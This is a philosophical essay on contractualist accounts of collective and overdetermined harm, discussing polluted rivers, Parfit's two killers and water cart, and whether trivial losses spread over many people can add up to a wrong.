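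Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, works out more definite duties for situations without an effective norm. She considers harm that results when many people act without coordinating, and that is worse than the sum of any wrongful harms attributable to their individual acts. Like Scanlon, she asks which duties people could reasonably reject. But she doesn't commit to a ban on interpersonal aggregation, and she compares duties by how they would probably work in a society where most people, but not all, comply with moral norms.

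One of Kahn's examples is a polluted lake. Twenty people release chemical A into it, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless on its own, but any mixture of all three produces a gas, and the gas kills six people. Kahn compares two principles that would prevent these deaths if everyone complied.

The first principle comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and requires restraint only from the smallest group who could have prevented the harm, here the twenty people with chemical A. It inconveniences as few people as possible, but if even one of the twenty ignores it, the six people die. It also singles out the twenty only because there are fewer of them.

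Kahn prefers a principle, based on Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), that requires restraint from all ninety people. They must avoid acts that could help cause the harm as long as it is still "up in the air" whether the harm will occur. This principle restricts more people than Parfit's, but it is much more reliable. If one person with chemical A disobeys, there will still be no gas as long as everyone with chemical B, or everyone with chemical C, complies. People at risk from the gas could therefore reject Parfit's principle in favour of this one.

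On this account, people have a duty of restraint only if the outcome is undecided, so they are free to act in two situations. Someone who knows that no one else will visit a fragile wilderness may walk there, even though thousands of walkers would destroy it. People also need not hold back if the harm is certain to happen whatever people in their position do. Parfit's factory owner, whose filter would save no fish, therefore has no duty of restraint.

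Kahn thinks restraint is only a stopgap, because it asks people to make sacrifices without any assurance that enough others will join them. In the long run, she argues, people have collectivization duties, which are duties to create or reform institutions that can prevent the harm. A government can choose one solution, divide the burdens and penalise people who ignore the rules, which makes everyone more confident that their efforts won't be wasted. Depending on the circumstances and what others are doing, a person might join a political party, petition the government or start a new organisation. Kahn leaves open whether these duties fall on people who contribute to the harm, those who benefit from it, those best able to organise, or everyone.

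Kahn and Scanlon agree that private restraint doesn't fulfill a person's whole duty. But Scanlon leaves it unclear whether people must hold back at all before there is a norm, while Kahn says they must if serious harm is imminent and restraint could still help prevent it. This is an advantage of her account, since the people who drink from the river can't wait for the town to finish its discussions. Her account also departs somewhat from Scanlon's theory, because when she calls a scheme of duties better, she means better all things considered, counting both how much good it does and how fair it is. A contractualist who keeps the individualist restriction would have to show that some individual has a strong enough complaint against each alternative.

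### Murphy's objection that morality is not legislation

In *Nonlegislative Justification* (2021), Liam Murphy rejects judging an act by what would happen if people generally accepted a principle. He argues that this treats moral philosophy as if it were making law. A legislature can expect most people to obey the rules it passes, so it has good reason to consider the effects of general obedience. But a philosopher who thinks up a principle can't expect anyone to follow it, and Murphy sees no reason why its effects in an imaginary world should determine what anyone must do in the real one.

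Murphy gives the example of zoning. Suppose he correctly works out a stricter zoning code that would be better for New York than the existing one. He writes that it would be "mad" to tell his neighbours that their legal renovations are morally forbidden because they violate his code. He is equally sceptical of a popular argument against taking a person's kidney by force to save someone else's life, which is that everyone would live in fear if people accepted a principle permitting it. He asks how that fear could make it wrong to take a kidney in a world where most people reject the principle and so have no reason for that fear.

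The same doubt applies to the river. If one person pours paint into it and no one else ever will, nobody loses a thousand units. If all the others will keep pouring no matter what he does, each drinker loses 999 units anyway, and his restraint saves each of them one unit. In both cases, the complaint meant to condemn him is about a loss that he neither causes nor prevents.

Murphy still thinks people should be able to justify their treatment of others by comparing reasons, but he wants principles for "cases like this in circumstances like these". He also accepts one form of accumulation. If I accept a principle for this case, I should be prepared to follow it in similar cases later, so the total burden it would place on me is relevant. This supports Scanlon's point about agents, but it doesn't help the drinkers. At most, it lets them complain about everything one person will pour over a lifetime,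 and as the table shows, that person's thousand cans harm each drinker less than a ban would harm that person.

One way to answer Murphy is to look for the right principle at each possible level of acceptance, instead of assuming full acceptance. Murphy replies that this leaves too much undetermined, because we can't say what life would be like if 60 per cent of people accepted a principle unless we know what the other 40 per cent would do. They might be anything from followers of Kant to "crazed psychopaths". Suikkanen has suggested assuming that they would behave like the people who reject conventional morality today. But as Murphy points out, someone who rejects a new principle might stick to conventional morality.

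Scanlon's revision is a better answer, at least where there is a norm. If most people in the town already take their paint to the depot, nobody has to imagine their compliance. Murphy himself says that "What if everyone did that?" is a good question for a child who wants to throw paper out of the car onto a clean street, and Scanlon cites him on this point. The question is useless on a street where everyone already litters.

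Murphy would not be fully satisfied, since he denies that a justified practice automatically gives each person a duty to follow its rules on every occasion. Scanlon replies that everyone has reason to reject a principle permitting violations. But each drinker loses only one unit from a single violation. The drinkers lose much more only if many people violate the norm, which by assumption doesn't happen. Scanlon therefore seems to need the imagined world after all, or else a complaint about the single violation that is stronger than a one-unit loss.

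### Unfairness as the complaint about a single act

Salomon (2025), in *What If Everyone Did That?*, offers a complaint of this kind. He takes the question in the title to express one of many possible objections to an act, namely that the agent is making an exception of himself. If I litter in a neighbourhood that is clean because others hold on to their rubbish, I rely on their restraint and treat myself as special. A neighbour can complain that I have arbitrarily favoured my interests over hers. Salomon thinks this complaint is plausibly stronger than mine about having to carry my rubbish home. If so, somebody has a sufficient complaint about a single trivial act, and a contractualist can reach it without imagining that anyone behaves differently than they do.

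This gives the Principle of Established Practices much of the support it needs, but the complaint may belong to the wrong people. Suppose that everyone who uses paint lives upstream and everyone who drinks the water lives downstream. When one upstream resident breaks the norm, the neighbours who took their cans to the depot can complain of unfairness. The people downstream have made no such effort, so they can complain only of one unit of harm. It would be strange if polluting their water were wrong mainly because it was unfair to the other potential polluters.

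Nefsky makes a related point about the helpers with their pints of water in the desert. If fairness only requires me not to keep what others have given up, I can satisfy it by pouring my pint on the ground. An adequate reason to put it in the cart must concern the thirsty men. She also notes that the appeal to fairness has no force until others have started to cooperate. Salomon accepts this limit. If nobody in a society has begun to reduce their emissions, someone who drives a car that burns a lot of fuel is not taking advantage of anyone's restraint.

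### Principles made for people who act alone

If contractualists may write conditions into their principles, a polluter can propose a principle that suits him, "You may pour if nobody else does." Suppose that everyone accepts this and can tell whether anyone else is pouring. The river then receives at most one can, so no drinker loses more than one unit, whereas the one pourer would lose five under a complete ban. No drinker can therefore reject the permission in favour of the ban. The same reasoning would allow the torturer's nephew to press the button when nobody else is at work, provided that he gained more from pressing it than any victim lost from one step of pain.

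This is not obviously a mistake when the agent is alone by chance. A hermit who pours out the only can of paint in the valley does very little harm, and Kahn allows her walker into the wilderness for a similar reason. The problem arises when a thousand people want to pour paint and one of them is alone only because the rest have held back.

A contractualist has a good reply in that case. The other 999 would each like to save five units too, and Scanlon lets them object that the principle gives this advantage to whoever gets to the river first. A rota or a lottery would give everyone an equal chance and do the drinkers no more harm, so the 999 can reject the polluter's principle in favour of one of these. If the town used a rota, the person whose turn it was would do nothing wrong by pouring, which seems correct.

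In his 1998 book, Scanlon also objects that such finely adjusted principles create uncertainty and require people to gather more information. Residents would have to find out what everyone else was doing, and if several wrongly thought they were alone, the people drinking the water would suffer. Murphy thinks this confuses justification with the drafting of laws. If someone knows that he is alone, it is hard to see why other people's likely mistakes should count against him.

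Salomon discusses a fishing village where everyone uses small nets. If all the villagers switched to trawlers, they would destroy the fish stock, but a single trawler would do no damage, and its owner could spend the extra income on the village. Some philosophers think one villager may therefore buy a trawler. Salomon is less sure. He thinks buying one would be unfair to the others, who would also like a trawler, but that the benefit to the village might outweigh the unfairness.

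Conditional principles cause a different problem when some people are already doing harm. Parfit showed this with pacifism, and the argument also works for the river. Compare three principles:

- Never pour paint into the river.
- Don't pour unless someone else does, and then only if you have no reasonable alternative.
- Don't pour unless someone else does, and then pour as much as you can.

If everyone accepted any one of these principles, nobody would pour, and the river would be equally clean. No one would have a stronger complaint against one principle than against another, even though the last is plainly absurd. So assuming general acceptance gives us no guidance about what to do once somebody has started pouring.

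The usual remedy is to assume that most people, say 90 per cent, accept a principle, but not everyone, so that there are always some wrongdoers for the rest to respond to. Salomon answers with an imagined world in which charities are vindictive when poorly funded. If 90 per cent of well-off people gave, their donations would end poverty, but with fewer donors the charities do more harm than good with the money. Few people in this world actually give, so those who follow a theory that assumes 90 per cent acceptance will donate and make things worse. Choosing a different percentage doesn't help, because we can change the example to match.

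Perl's *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* sets out a dilemma for every theory that bases right and wrong on patterns of group behaviour, including, in his view, Scanlon's. If the theory appeals to merely possible patterns, facts about things that never happen can change what is right. Gideon Rosen illustrated this with a gremlin who would cause disaster if everyone agreed on any morality better than that of the Roman aristocracy under Caligula. People never do agree, so the gremlin never acts, yet under such a theory his existence would make it permissible to beat slaves. If the theory appeals only to actual patterns, it seems to imply that no one has to keep promises in a war of all against all, where nobody cooperates.

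Perl thinks the objection about actual patterns begs the question, because it assumes that our moral intuitions can show how right and wrong would change if the facts were very different. Scanlon doesn't need to go that far. He can say that people's reasons to object to assault and deception don't depend on what others accept, so these remain wrong even in a war of all against all. Only the wrongness of pollution and similar harms depends on actual norms. Where there is no norm about paint, he can accept that pouring out a single can violates nothing, and still criticise people for not trying to change the situation.

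### Driving through Harvard Square at 5 a.m.

Many harmless acts would cause trouble if everyone did them. Scanlon's example is driving through Harvard Square, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, at five o'clock every Wednesday morning. If every driver in the area did this, there would be a terrible traffic jam, but it would be absurd to conclude that the few people who do it are acting wrongly.

The conclusion doesn't follow from contractualism, because a contractualist imagines everyone accepting a principle, not everyone performing an act. If everyone accepted that convenience, habit or pure amusement was a sufficient reason to drive through the square at that hour, hardly anything would change, since most people would rather be asleep, and nobody would have a complaint. But if everyone accepted that convenience was a sufficient reason to pour paint into the river, a great many people would do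 it, because nearly everyone finds it convenient.

People who stay in bed also aren't holding back for anyone's sake, so the early driver doesn't take advantage of them. Salomon discusses a similar example from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, in which a farmer called Dalrymple wants to become a dentist. There would be a famine if everyone gave up farming, but she seems to do nothing wrong by leaving. Salomon thinks whether she may leave depends on her neighbours. She is free to go if many of them love farming, but if they all hate it and stay only because somebody has to grow the food, they can reasonably ask why she should be the one to leave.

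To apply Salomon's test, we therefore consider what would happen if everyone acted as Dalrymple does in her circumstances. The answer depends on how we describe what she does. If everyone in the contented village pursued their own dreams, plenty of people would go on farming, but if everyone became a dentist, they would starve. Scanlon's emphasis on reasons helps us choose between these descriptions. Dalrymple acts on the principle that a strong preference for another career is a sufficient reason to leave. Her contented neighbours could all accept that principle without anyone going hungry, because they have no such preference and so it gives them no reason to leave.

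## Two killers, either of whom would have been enough

Every can of paint in the river does each drinker some harm, however small. But some contributions to a serious harm leave the victim no worse off. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that two people, X and Y, shoot him at the same moment, and that either shot would have killed him. If X had not fired, Y's shot would still have killed Parfit, and if Y had not fired, X's would have.

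This problem differs from that of tiny effects. When a torturer turns a dial by one step, the victim may not feel it, but a thousand steps add up to agony. The marginal effect of X's shot, meaning the difference it makes given what everyone else does, is zero. The same is true of Y's shot, so the sum of their marginal effects is also zero, even though the victim dies. A contractualist would therefore gain nothing here by dropping the individualist restriction and pooling complaints, because neither shot's marginal effect gives anyone a complaint to pool.

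### The full water cart

Parfit's water cart example shows how a contribution with a small effect can come to have none. Each pint gives the thirsty men a little more water until the cart is full, say at a thousand pints, and any pint after that is wasted.

Parfit noticed that a latecomer who adds a pint to the full cart affects whether the earlier pints make a difference, even if she isn't one of the people who help the men. If any of the thousand earlier helpers had kept a pint back, hers would have taken its place. So now nobody's pint has made a difference, though the men are drinking water that these people brought.

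Parfit concluded that we have to ask what each person had reason to believe. The earlier helpers did not expect a latecomer, so each had good reason to pour. The latecomer can see that the cart is full, so she has no such reason. In his terms, she would be joining a group that is too large, because at least one member could have held back without reducing the benefit.

Parfit states this rule only for benefits. The corresponding rule for harms would be that nobody has a moral reason to stay out of a harmful group that is already too large. Under that rule, X would have no moral reason not to fire if he knew that Y was about to. But surely X may not shoot, even though the latecomer may pour her pint on the ground, so an adequate account of the two killers has to explain why the cases differ.

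### Parfit's answer in 1984

Parfit had a good reason for saying that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose I can save either one man's life or another man's arm, and someone else will certainly save the life if I don't. I ought to save the arm, and I would choose wrongly if I counted the first man's survival as a benefit that only I could give him. But the same definition implies that neither X nor Y harms the man they shoot.

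American tort law takes a different approach. Sebok (2024) discusses section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. When two wrongful acts injure someone simultaneously and either would have been enough, section 27 treats each as a completed tort. It also treats a wrongful act as a completed tort when the other cause was innocent.

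Parfit kept his definition and appealed to the group, as he did with the Harmless Torturers. Each man acts wrongly because X and Y together harm their victim, who would have lived if both had acted differently. But the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. To exclude Astaire, Parfit specified that the group that does the harm is the smallest one of which this is true.

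Parfit tested the idea on two cases of poisoning. In both, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In one case, Y would have killed him anyway, so both would have had to act differently for the victim to live. X and Y therefore harm him together, and both act wrongly. In the other case, Y acts only because the victim is already doomed and the act that kills him will save someone else's life. Without the poison the victim would have lived, so the smallest group is X alone. Parfit thinks that Y does what he ought to do.

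Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, objects that the pair of shots doesn't harm the victim either, by Parfit's own definition. To find out whether X's shot does harm, we imagine the world without it and leave everything else as it was, including Y's shot. If we treat the pair the same way, we should imagine the smallest change that removes the pair, which is to remove one shot and leave the other. The victim still dies. Parfit can stipulate that both shots disappear, but then he needs a reason to use a different comparison for groups than for single acts.

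### His answer in 1988

In his unfinished draft, Parfit thought he had been wrong to infer that each man acts wrongly because the two act wrongly together. He now called an act objectively right if it is what a person ought to do given all the facts, and subjectively right if it is what the person ought to do given what he has reason to believe.

What we ought to do given what we know can differ from what we ought to do given all the facts. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and the water is rising. We can close only one of three gates. Closing the first saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. We ought to close the third gate, even though we are certain that we ought to close a different one if we knew where the men were.

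Neither killer acts wrongly in the objective sense, because neither shot makes the outcome worse. But blame depends on whether they act wrongly in the subjective sense. If the two fire by coincidence, each believes that he is ending a life that would otherwise continue. Parfit thought that each then deserves as much blame as a successful murderer, even though there are two of them. In his view, blame depends on what people intend and try to do, so it doesn't matter whose bullet killed the victim.

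The case is harder if each man fires because he knows the other will. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly by making the other more likely to do it. If they made no agreement but there is the slightest chance that the other man won't shoot, each should hold his fire, because doing so can't make things worse and might save a life.

In the remaining case, the men made no agreement, and each is rightly certain that the other will shoot. Here Parfit could only ask about their motives. They might be obeying orders, or each might want to spare the other the burden of being the one who killed. Parfit thought that acting on such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details. But blaming a man's motives does not explain why he is not permitted to shoot, and the draft never explains this for the case without an agreement.

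### Intending the death and causing it

In *Overdetermination and Obligation*, Victor Tadros rejects Parfit's view that an act's wrongness depends directly on what a group of acts brings about. He argues that intentions distinguish wrong from permissible acts in these cases. Intentions also affect what others may do to punish the agent or defend against him, and what compensation he owes.

This seems to give the right result for the two killers. Parfit said that a man who knows his bullet is redundant does not intend to kill, in the sense of shortening a life. But people can aim at something that is certain to happen without them, and X, who takes careful aim at the victim's heart, is trying to make his own bullet fatal. An appeal to intentions also distinguishes X from the Y who kills a poisoned man while saving someone else. It is less useful for overdetermined pollution. The factory owner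 whose waste flows into a lake that is already dead does not aim to harm anybody, so if he acts wrongly, it must be for another reason.

In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland look for the explanation in causation. In their example, Robinson lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises, and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough, so Robinson would have drowned even without Tom's load.

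Some lawyers and philosophers would count Tom as a cause because his load is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the flood. Tom's load and any 39 others make up such a set. X's shot passes this test more easily, since it was sufficient without Y's. But Barry and Øverland think the test counts too many things as causes. If Bill's rock shatters a window and Ben's rock then flies through the hole, Ben's throw also passes the test, although his rock never touched the glass.

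Barry and Øverland prefer to look at what physically happened. If the 51 loads went in one after another, the first forty flooded the island and the last eleven contributed nothing. If all of them went in together, every load contributed to the flood, and about 78 per cent of each was needed. Tom can't know beforehand whether his load will be one of those that flood the island. They think the strength of his reason not to shovel depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely he is to be among those who cause it.

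On this account, each of the two killers has a strong reason not to fire. If both bullets do fatal damage at once, each man is certain to be part of the cause. If one bullet arrives first, and either is equally likely to, each man has a one-in-two chance of causing the death. But with 51 gunmen and a victim whom a single bullet will kill, that chance falls to one in 51. Barry and Øverland accept that each gunman's reason not to fire is then weaker. They also think that firing as one of the 51 is less serious than subjecting someone to Russian roulette with a 51-chamber gun, because only the roulette player might kill someone who would otherwise have lived. Still, it is odd that each additional murderer should weaken the others' reason not to fire.

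They conclude, more plausibly, that it is easier to justify contributing to a harm that will happen anyway than to justify making it happen. Tom may shovel his waste into the lake if he has to do so to save someone else from drowning, but not to help Alice tidy her garden. If he is digging for precious stones, he owes a share of the profit to Robinson, or to Robinson's relatives if it is too late to pay him.

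*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) raises three objections to this account. One is that it leaves out people who know they can't be part of the cause. In an example adapted from Kagan, a shop orders another 25 chickens whenever it has sold 25, and 67 customers come in one day. The last 17 know that their purchases trigger nothing, so the account gives them no reason to refrain, although many people think there is still something wrong with buying factory-farmed chicken. Another is that the benefits of an act too easily outweigh a small chance of being part of the cause.

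The remaining objection is the most serious for a contractualist. If Robinson will drown whatever Tom does, why should it matter whether Tom's waste is part of what drowns him? Barry and Øverland could reply that Tom changes the details, and that perhaps Robinson dies some minutes earlier because of him, which would give Robinson a complaint. But neither of the two killers need make any such difference. The second bullet hits a man who would die at that moment anyway, and he has no obvious reason to prefer being shot once to being shot twice.

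### Tendencies, help and security

Petersson suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on luck or on the number of killers. X's shot starts a process that will kill the victim unless something else kills him first, and in that sense it tends to cause his death. This is true whether there is one other gunman or fifty, and it is also true of the poisoner whose victim dies of something else before the poison works. Petersson does not insist that such tendencies matter morally. He argues that anyone who thinks an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set like X's and Y's has to say what qualifies it for the set, and that the qualifying feature, not the membership, makes the act wrong.

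A referee gave Petersson a case in which X's shot kills a victim whom Y is also killing, and saves another person's life. Petersson replied that X does the right thing, but that the shot's tendency to kill still counts against it. If X could have saved the other person in some other way, X ought to have done so. That seems correct. The full water cart is a more awkward case for Petersson's view. Some of the latecomer's water may end up in the men's cups, in place of other water that spills. If a tendency to kill counts against a redundant shot, a tendency to relieve thirst should apparently count in favour of adding a redundant pint.

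Nefsky's account, which Kahn adapted for the polluted lake, handles the cart better. On this account, an act can help only while the outcome is undecided. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) points out a further condition, that the number of people who act that way could be part of what decides the outcome. Suppose people bail out a leaking ship with buckets, not knowing that infallible pumps will start just in time to save it. If they empty the ship before the pumps start, each bucket is part of what saved it, but no bucket helped in Nefsky's sense, because the ship was never going to sink. Similarly, another pint doesn't help once the cart is full.

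The same reasoning gives neither killer a reason not to fire if the other is certain to. While it is uncertain whether Y will fire, X's shot might help bring about the death, but it might also be the only shot, so the ordinary risk of killing someone already explains why X should not fire. Once Y is certain to fire, the death is guaranteed and X's shot is superfluous, like the latecomer's pint. This is expected, since Nefsky does not mean to cover inevitable harms. Asker argues that her account fails by Nefsky's own standards even in the cases it is meant to cover. One of those standards is to find reasons that a minor convenience can't outweigh. James Fanciullo's *What is the point of helping?* goes further and suggests that we may never have a reason to help in Nefsky's sense.

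Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, a thesis that includes joint papers with Caroline Touborg, argues that a redundant act can still make a difference. Even if an outcome will occur anyway, an act can make it more secure by moving it closer to happening or further from not happening. If only Y fires, one change would save the victim, but if X fires as well, two changes would be needed. X's shot therefore makes the death more secure, and Gunnemyr and Touborg hold that people have reason not to make bad outcomes more secure.

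Security depends on which possibilities we treat as relevant. If we ignore the possibility that Y will hold his fire, X's shot doesn't make the death any more secure. To condemn X, we have to count that possibility even when Y is certain to fire. One natural justification is that Y is free not to fire. By contrast, nobody is going to take water out of the full cart, so another pint doesn't make the men's drink any more secure. The appeal to security distinguishes the killers from the latecomer better than the other accounts that rely on an act's relation to the outcome.

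But suppose we replace Y with a falling rock that is certain to crush the victim at the instant X fires. If X's shot was wrong because Y was free to do otherwise, then X may now fire, since a rock has no such freedom. That is hard to believe. Parfit's question about the torturer's nephew applies here too. It shouldn't matter whether the rest of the harm comes from another person or from Nature.

### A principle that lets both of them shoot

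None of these accounts covers what the victim could object to. A contractualist can start by treating the excuse each killer would offer as a principle: "You may shoot if someone else will kill the victim anyway." Suppose X and Y both accept this principle and have a grudge against the victim.

| | Y fires | Y holds his fire |
|---|---|---|
| **X fires** | Victim dies, and neither breaks the principle | Victim dies, and X breaks the principle |
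| **X holds his fire** | Victim dies, and Y breaks the principle | Victim lives, and neither breaks the principle |

If each killer expects the other to fire, both can follow the principle and still murder a man together. They can fire at the same moment, so neither has to go first. A similar principle that permits pouring paint into the river once somebody else has started is less harmful, because whoever starts has broken it.

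An ordinary ban on killing allows only the outcome in which neither man shoots. The victim would lose the rest of his life under a principle that permitted the killing, whereas the ban denies each killer only the satisfaction of a grudge. The victim can therefore reasonably reject the permissive principle, so both men act wrongly. This explanation keeps what was attractive in Parfit's 1984 answer, that we should compare what happened with what would have happened if both had acted differently. But it doesn't require a group that does harm or a group that has a complaint, because the victim objects on his own behalf to a principle that would let two people kill him.

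X might propose a narrower principle that lets him shoot only if someone else is about to kill the victim and would do so whatever principles other people accepted. X and Y can't both use this as an excuse if each is waiting for the other. The principle applies only when one of them is a murderer who follows no principle.

### When the other man is a murderer

Suppose Y is such a murderer and never misses. (If he might miss, X's bullet adds to the danger and the victim has an ordinary complaint.) The victim dies at the same moment whether the rest of us accept X's principle or reject it. The permission doesn't seem to make him worse off, while the ban prevents X from satisfying his grudge. If we compare only those effects, X has the stronger complaint.

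For Scanlon, our reasons for objecting to being killed, assaulted or lied to do not depend on what other people accept. X therefore can't use Y's contempt for morality as an excuse, the way a polluter might use a town's lack of any norm about paint.

But Scanlon's claim is about what other people accept, whereas X's excuse is about what another person will do. Y's views don't change the victim's reasons for wanting to live, but if Y will shoot him anyway, X's restraint wouldn't save his life. To show that the victim still has a complaint against X, a contractualist must find some other way in which X's principle burdens the victim.

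One candidate is recognition. A person may want others to regard his life as off limits, whether or not he survives. Scanlon agrees that this matters to people, but he treats the status it gives them as part of what makes morality worth caring about, not as a reason for rejecting principles. If the victim appealed to recognition, he would also come close to complaining that X wrongs him, which is what the comparison was supposed to establish.

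Security is a better candidate. Scanlon argues that people have reason to want assurance that others will not kill them, as well as reason to want not to be killed. Under X's principle, anyone with one determined enemy would lose this assurance about everybody else. Once the enemy was about to kill that person, any neighbour with a smaller grudge would be free to join in. Nobody has a comparably strong reason to want the freedom to shoot people who are about to die.

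A critic could reply that assurance is worthless to a man whom Y is certain to kill in the next second. That is true at that moment, but the reasons that count are generic, and people live with a principle long before it applies to them. Murphy would add that people lose this assurance only in an imaginary world where they accept X's principle. His objection is weaker here than it was about the river, because a person in the actual world can want this particular neighbour to be someone who would not kill him, even though another neighbour would. The complaint also holds if the other threat is a falling rock instead of Y.

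The victim therefore keeps a complaint, though a much weaker one than that of a man whom X deprives of forty years of life. It outweighs a killer's grudge or fee, but probably not another person's life. In Parfit's case of the poisoned man whose death saves someone else, the person who would be saved could object to a ban that would let her die to protect the assurance of a man with minutes left. Barry and Øverland reach a similar conclusion about Tom. A contractualist has more reason than they do to be careful, because patients near death would have much to fear from doctors who applied such a permission freely.

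A conscript in a firing squad may face execution if he refuses to fire. He has as much at stake as the person saved from drowning, and the prisoner will die whatever he does, so a contractualist should probably allow him to fire. But if he can aim wide without anyone noticing, he has no such excuse for aiming at the prisoner.

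## Small losses spread over very many people

Someone who drinks from the polluted river can reject a permission to pour paint because the small harms build up within her life. Other small losses never build up in anyone's life. Suppose Nora, a railway controller, records birdsong as a hobby. If she stops every train in her region for one minute, she will get a clean recording and save herself an hour of editing. A million passengers will arrive a minute late, and nothing like it will ever happen to them again.

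Together, the passengers lose a million minutes, or nearly two years. It seems clear that Nora shouldn't take that much time from them to save herself an hour. But if we compare complaints pairwise, she may stop the trains, because she stands to lose an hour and no passenger stands to lose more than a minute.

In the river case, judging the principle instead of the single act reversed this kind of result. Whether it does so here depends on whose trains the controllers stop.

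| Who uses the permission | Each controller's gain | Each passenger's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1 hour | 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 controllers, who all delay the same million people | 1 hour | 1,000 minutes | 1,900 years |
| 1,000 controllers, who each delay a different million people | 1 hour | 1 minute | 1,900 years |

If a thousand controllers delay the same people, each passenger loses almost seventeen hours and can reject the permission. If they delay different people, the total loss is just as large, but nobody loses more than a minute, so nobody has a complaint as strong as a controller's.

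A contractualist could reply that this principle is too narrow, and that we should assess a broader one, on which saving yourself an hour is sufficient reason to delay a million people by a minute each. If everyone acted on the broader principle once in their lives, the average person would gain an hour and lose a million minutes, so almost anyone could reject it. But this reply works only if many people get the chance to act on the principle. If very few ever do, it will delay hardly anyone by more than a minute. The reply also depends on what we add together. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, supports adding up the risks that one person faces from different activities, but she notes that contractualists have not settled which activities to include or over what period.

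### Why contractualists refused to add up the losses

Contractualists had a good reason for ignoring the number of people affected. In Scanlon's Transmitter Room case, adding up the pleasure of everyone watching a football match would mean leaving Jones, who is injured, in agony. Zhang's starker example is a choice between saving one person's life and preventing a large number of minor headaches. If only total well-being matters, we should let the person die when the number of headaches is large enough.

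Nora's case has the same structure as Jones's, since each of them has more at stake than any one of the people on the other side. A contractualist who protects Jones by refusing to add up the viewers' losses must therefore also refuse to add up the passengers' losses. But a satisfactory theory should be able to treat the two cases differently, because Jones needs rescuing from agony, while Nora wants to avoid a dull hour at a computer.

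### Forty years for Jack or five years for each of the others

Parfit thought that Scanlon had misdiagnosed the utilitarians' mistake. He compares two versions of the choice between treating Jack and treating other people, all of whom are now 25. The table shows the age at which each of them would die.

| | Jack | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **Case One:** no treatment | 30 | 70 |
| **Case One:** treat Jack | 70 | 70 |
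| **Case One:** treat the others | 30 | 75 |
| **Case Two:** no treatment | 30 | 30 |
| **Case Two:** treat Jack alone | 70 | 30 |
| **Case Two:** treat everyone | 35 | 35 |

In both cases Jack could gain forty years and nobody else could gain more than five. Pairwise comparison therefore favours Jack in both, however many others there are. In Case One, Parfit found it fairly plausible to treat Jack instead of eight, twelve, twenty or even more others, though not instead of a very large number. But he thought this was because Jack would otherwise die at 30 while the others lived to 70, not because Jack's gain was eight times as large as anyone else's.

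In Case Two everyone is equally badly off to begin with, and Parfit would treat them all even if there were only six others. Those six and Jack would gain 35 years in total, less than the 40 Jack could gain alone, but they would share the benefit more fairly. Parfit concluded that utilitarians are right to count people but wrong to think that the distribution of benefits and burdens makes no moral difference.

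Parfit therefore wanted Scanlon to give more weight to what he called the Contractualist Priority View, on which people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, makes the related argument that people sceptical about aggregation should be egalitarians. Fried is less sure that Parfit has found an alternative to utilitarianism. She points out that a utilitarian could agree with him about a case like Case One if an extra year is worth less to someone who has already lived to 70.

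Parfit's diagnosis partly distinguishes Nora from Jones. Nora is no worse off than her passengers, so their two years can outweigh her hour. Jones is much worse off than the viewers, so his claim is stronger than the amount of pain alone would make it. But unless his claim is infinitely stronger, the claims of a large enough audience will still outweigh it, just as the claims of enough other patients would outweigh Jack's in Case One.

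Parfit could try to avoid this by ignoring very small benefits. When he defended the claims of the other patients in Case Two, he noted that they would gain "significant amounts of five years per person", and a few minutes of football would not be a significant gain. But he argued elsewhere that ignoring such benefits is a mistake.

### The Triviality Problem

He did so in one of his last talks, under the name "the Triviality Problem". Parfit said many people believe we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give many people another minute each. Suppose a million doctors each face this choice with the same million patients. If every doctor gives one patient a year, and they spread the years evenly, each patient gains one year. If every doctor gives every patient a minute, each patient gains a million minutes, which is nearly two years. Parfit made the same point about pain.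 If each patient would otherwise suffer for two years, a million doctors who each spare every patient one minute of pain will together spare each patient almost all of it.

In his last example, each of a million people can avoid an hour of pain in one of two ways. One is to make a single other person suffer for a whole day, which is clearly wrong. The other is to make each of a million other people suffer for a millionth of a day, which is less than a tenth of a second. If all million people choose the second way, each avoids an hour of pain and each of the million others suffers for a day, though each choice on its own may seem to have no moral significance. He compared unnoticeable increases in pain to the movement of a clock's hour hand, which we can't see.

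These arguments are sound, but they rely on the small amounts going to the same people every time. A contractualist can therefore accept them without adding up different people's losses. Every patient could reject a principle that required doctors to give years instead of minutes, because they would all get less under it. If only one doctor ever faces the choice, either one patient gains a year or each patient gains a minute. Parfit's arithmetic then gives no reason to prefer the minutes.

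The same gap appears in his two explanations of why the Harmless Torturers act wrongly. In the talk he called them the single-act view, which adds up one torturer's effects on everyone, and the many-acts view, which appeals to what the torturers do together. He again defended the many-acts view as the one people would find more plausible. If we extend both views from pain to lost time, only the single-act view implies that Nora acts wrongly, because her act doesn't belong to any set of acts that together take a lot of time from any one person.

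Afterwards Anders Sandberg, a friend and former roommate of Parfit's, asked about the moral relevance of Apple laptops starting half a second more slowly. Someone who starts a laptop once a day for ten years would lose about half an hour. If a hundred million people did so, together they would lose almost 5,800 years, or about seventy lifetimes. By one listener's account, Parfit ignored the question. It is a good question because even after intrapersonal aggregation, each person's loss is only about half an hour.

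### How Scanlon came to count people

In his 1998 book, Scanlon thought the problem with pairwise comparison was that it gave the wrong answer in some cases. If a rescuer can save either one stranger on one rock or five on another, it seems wrong not to save the five, yet none of the five has a stronger complaint than the one. He now thinks the more basic problem is that pairwise comparison considers only the strongest reason on each side and so leaves out most people's reasons, while contractualists want principles they can justify by taking everyone's reasons into account.

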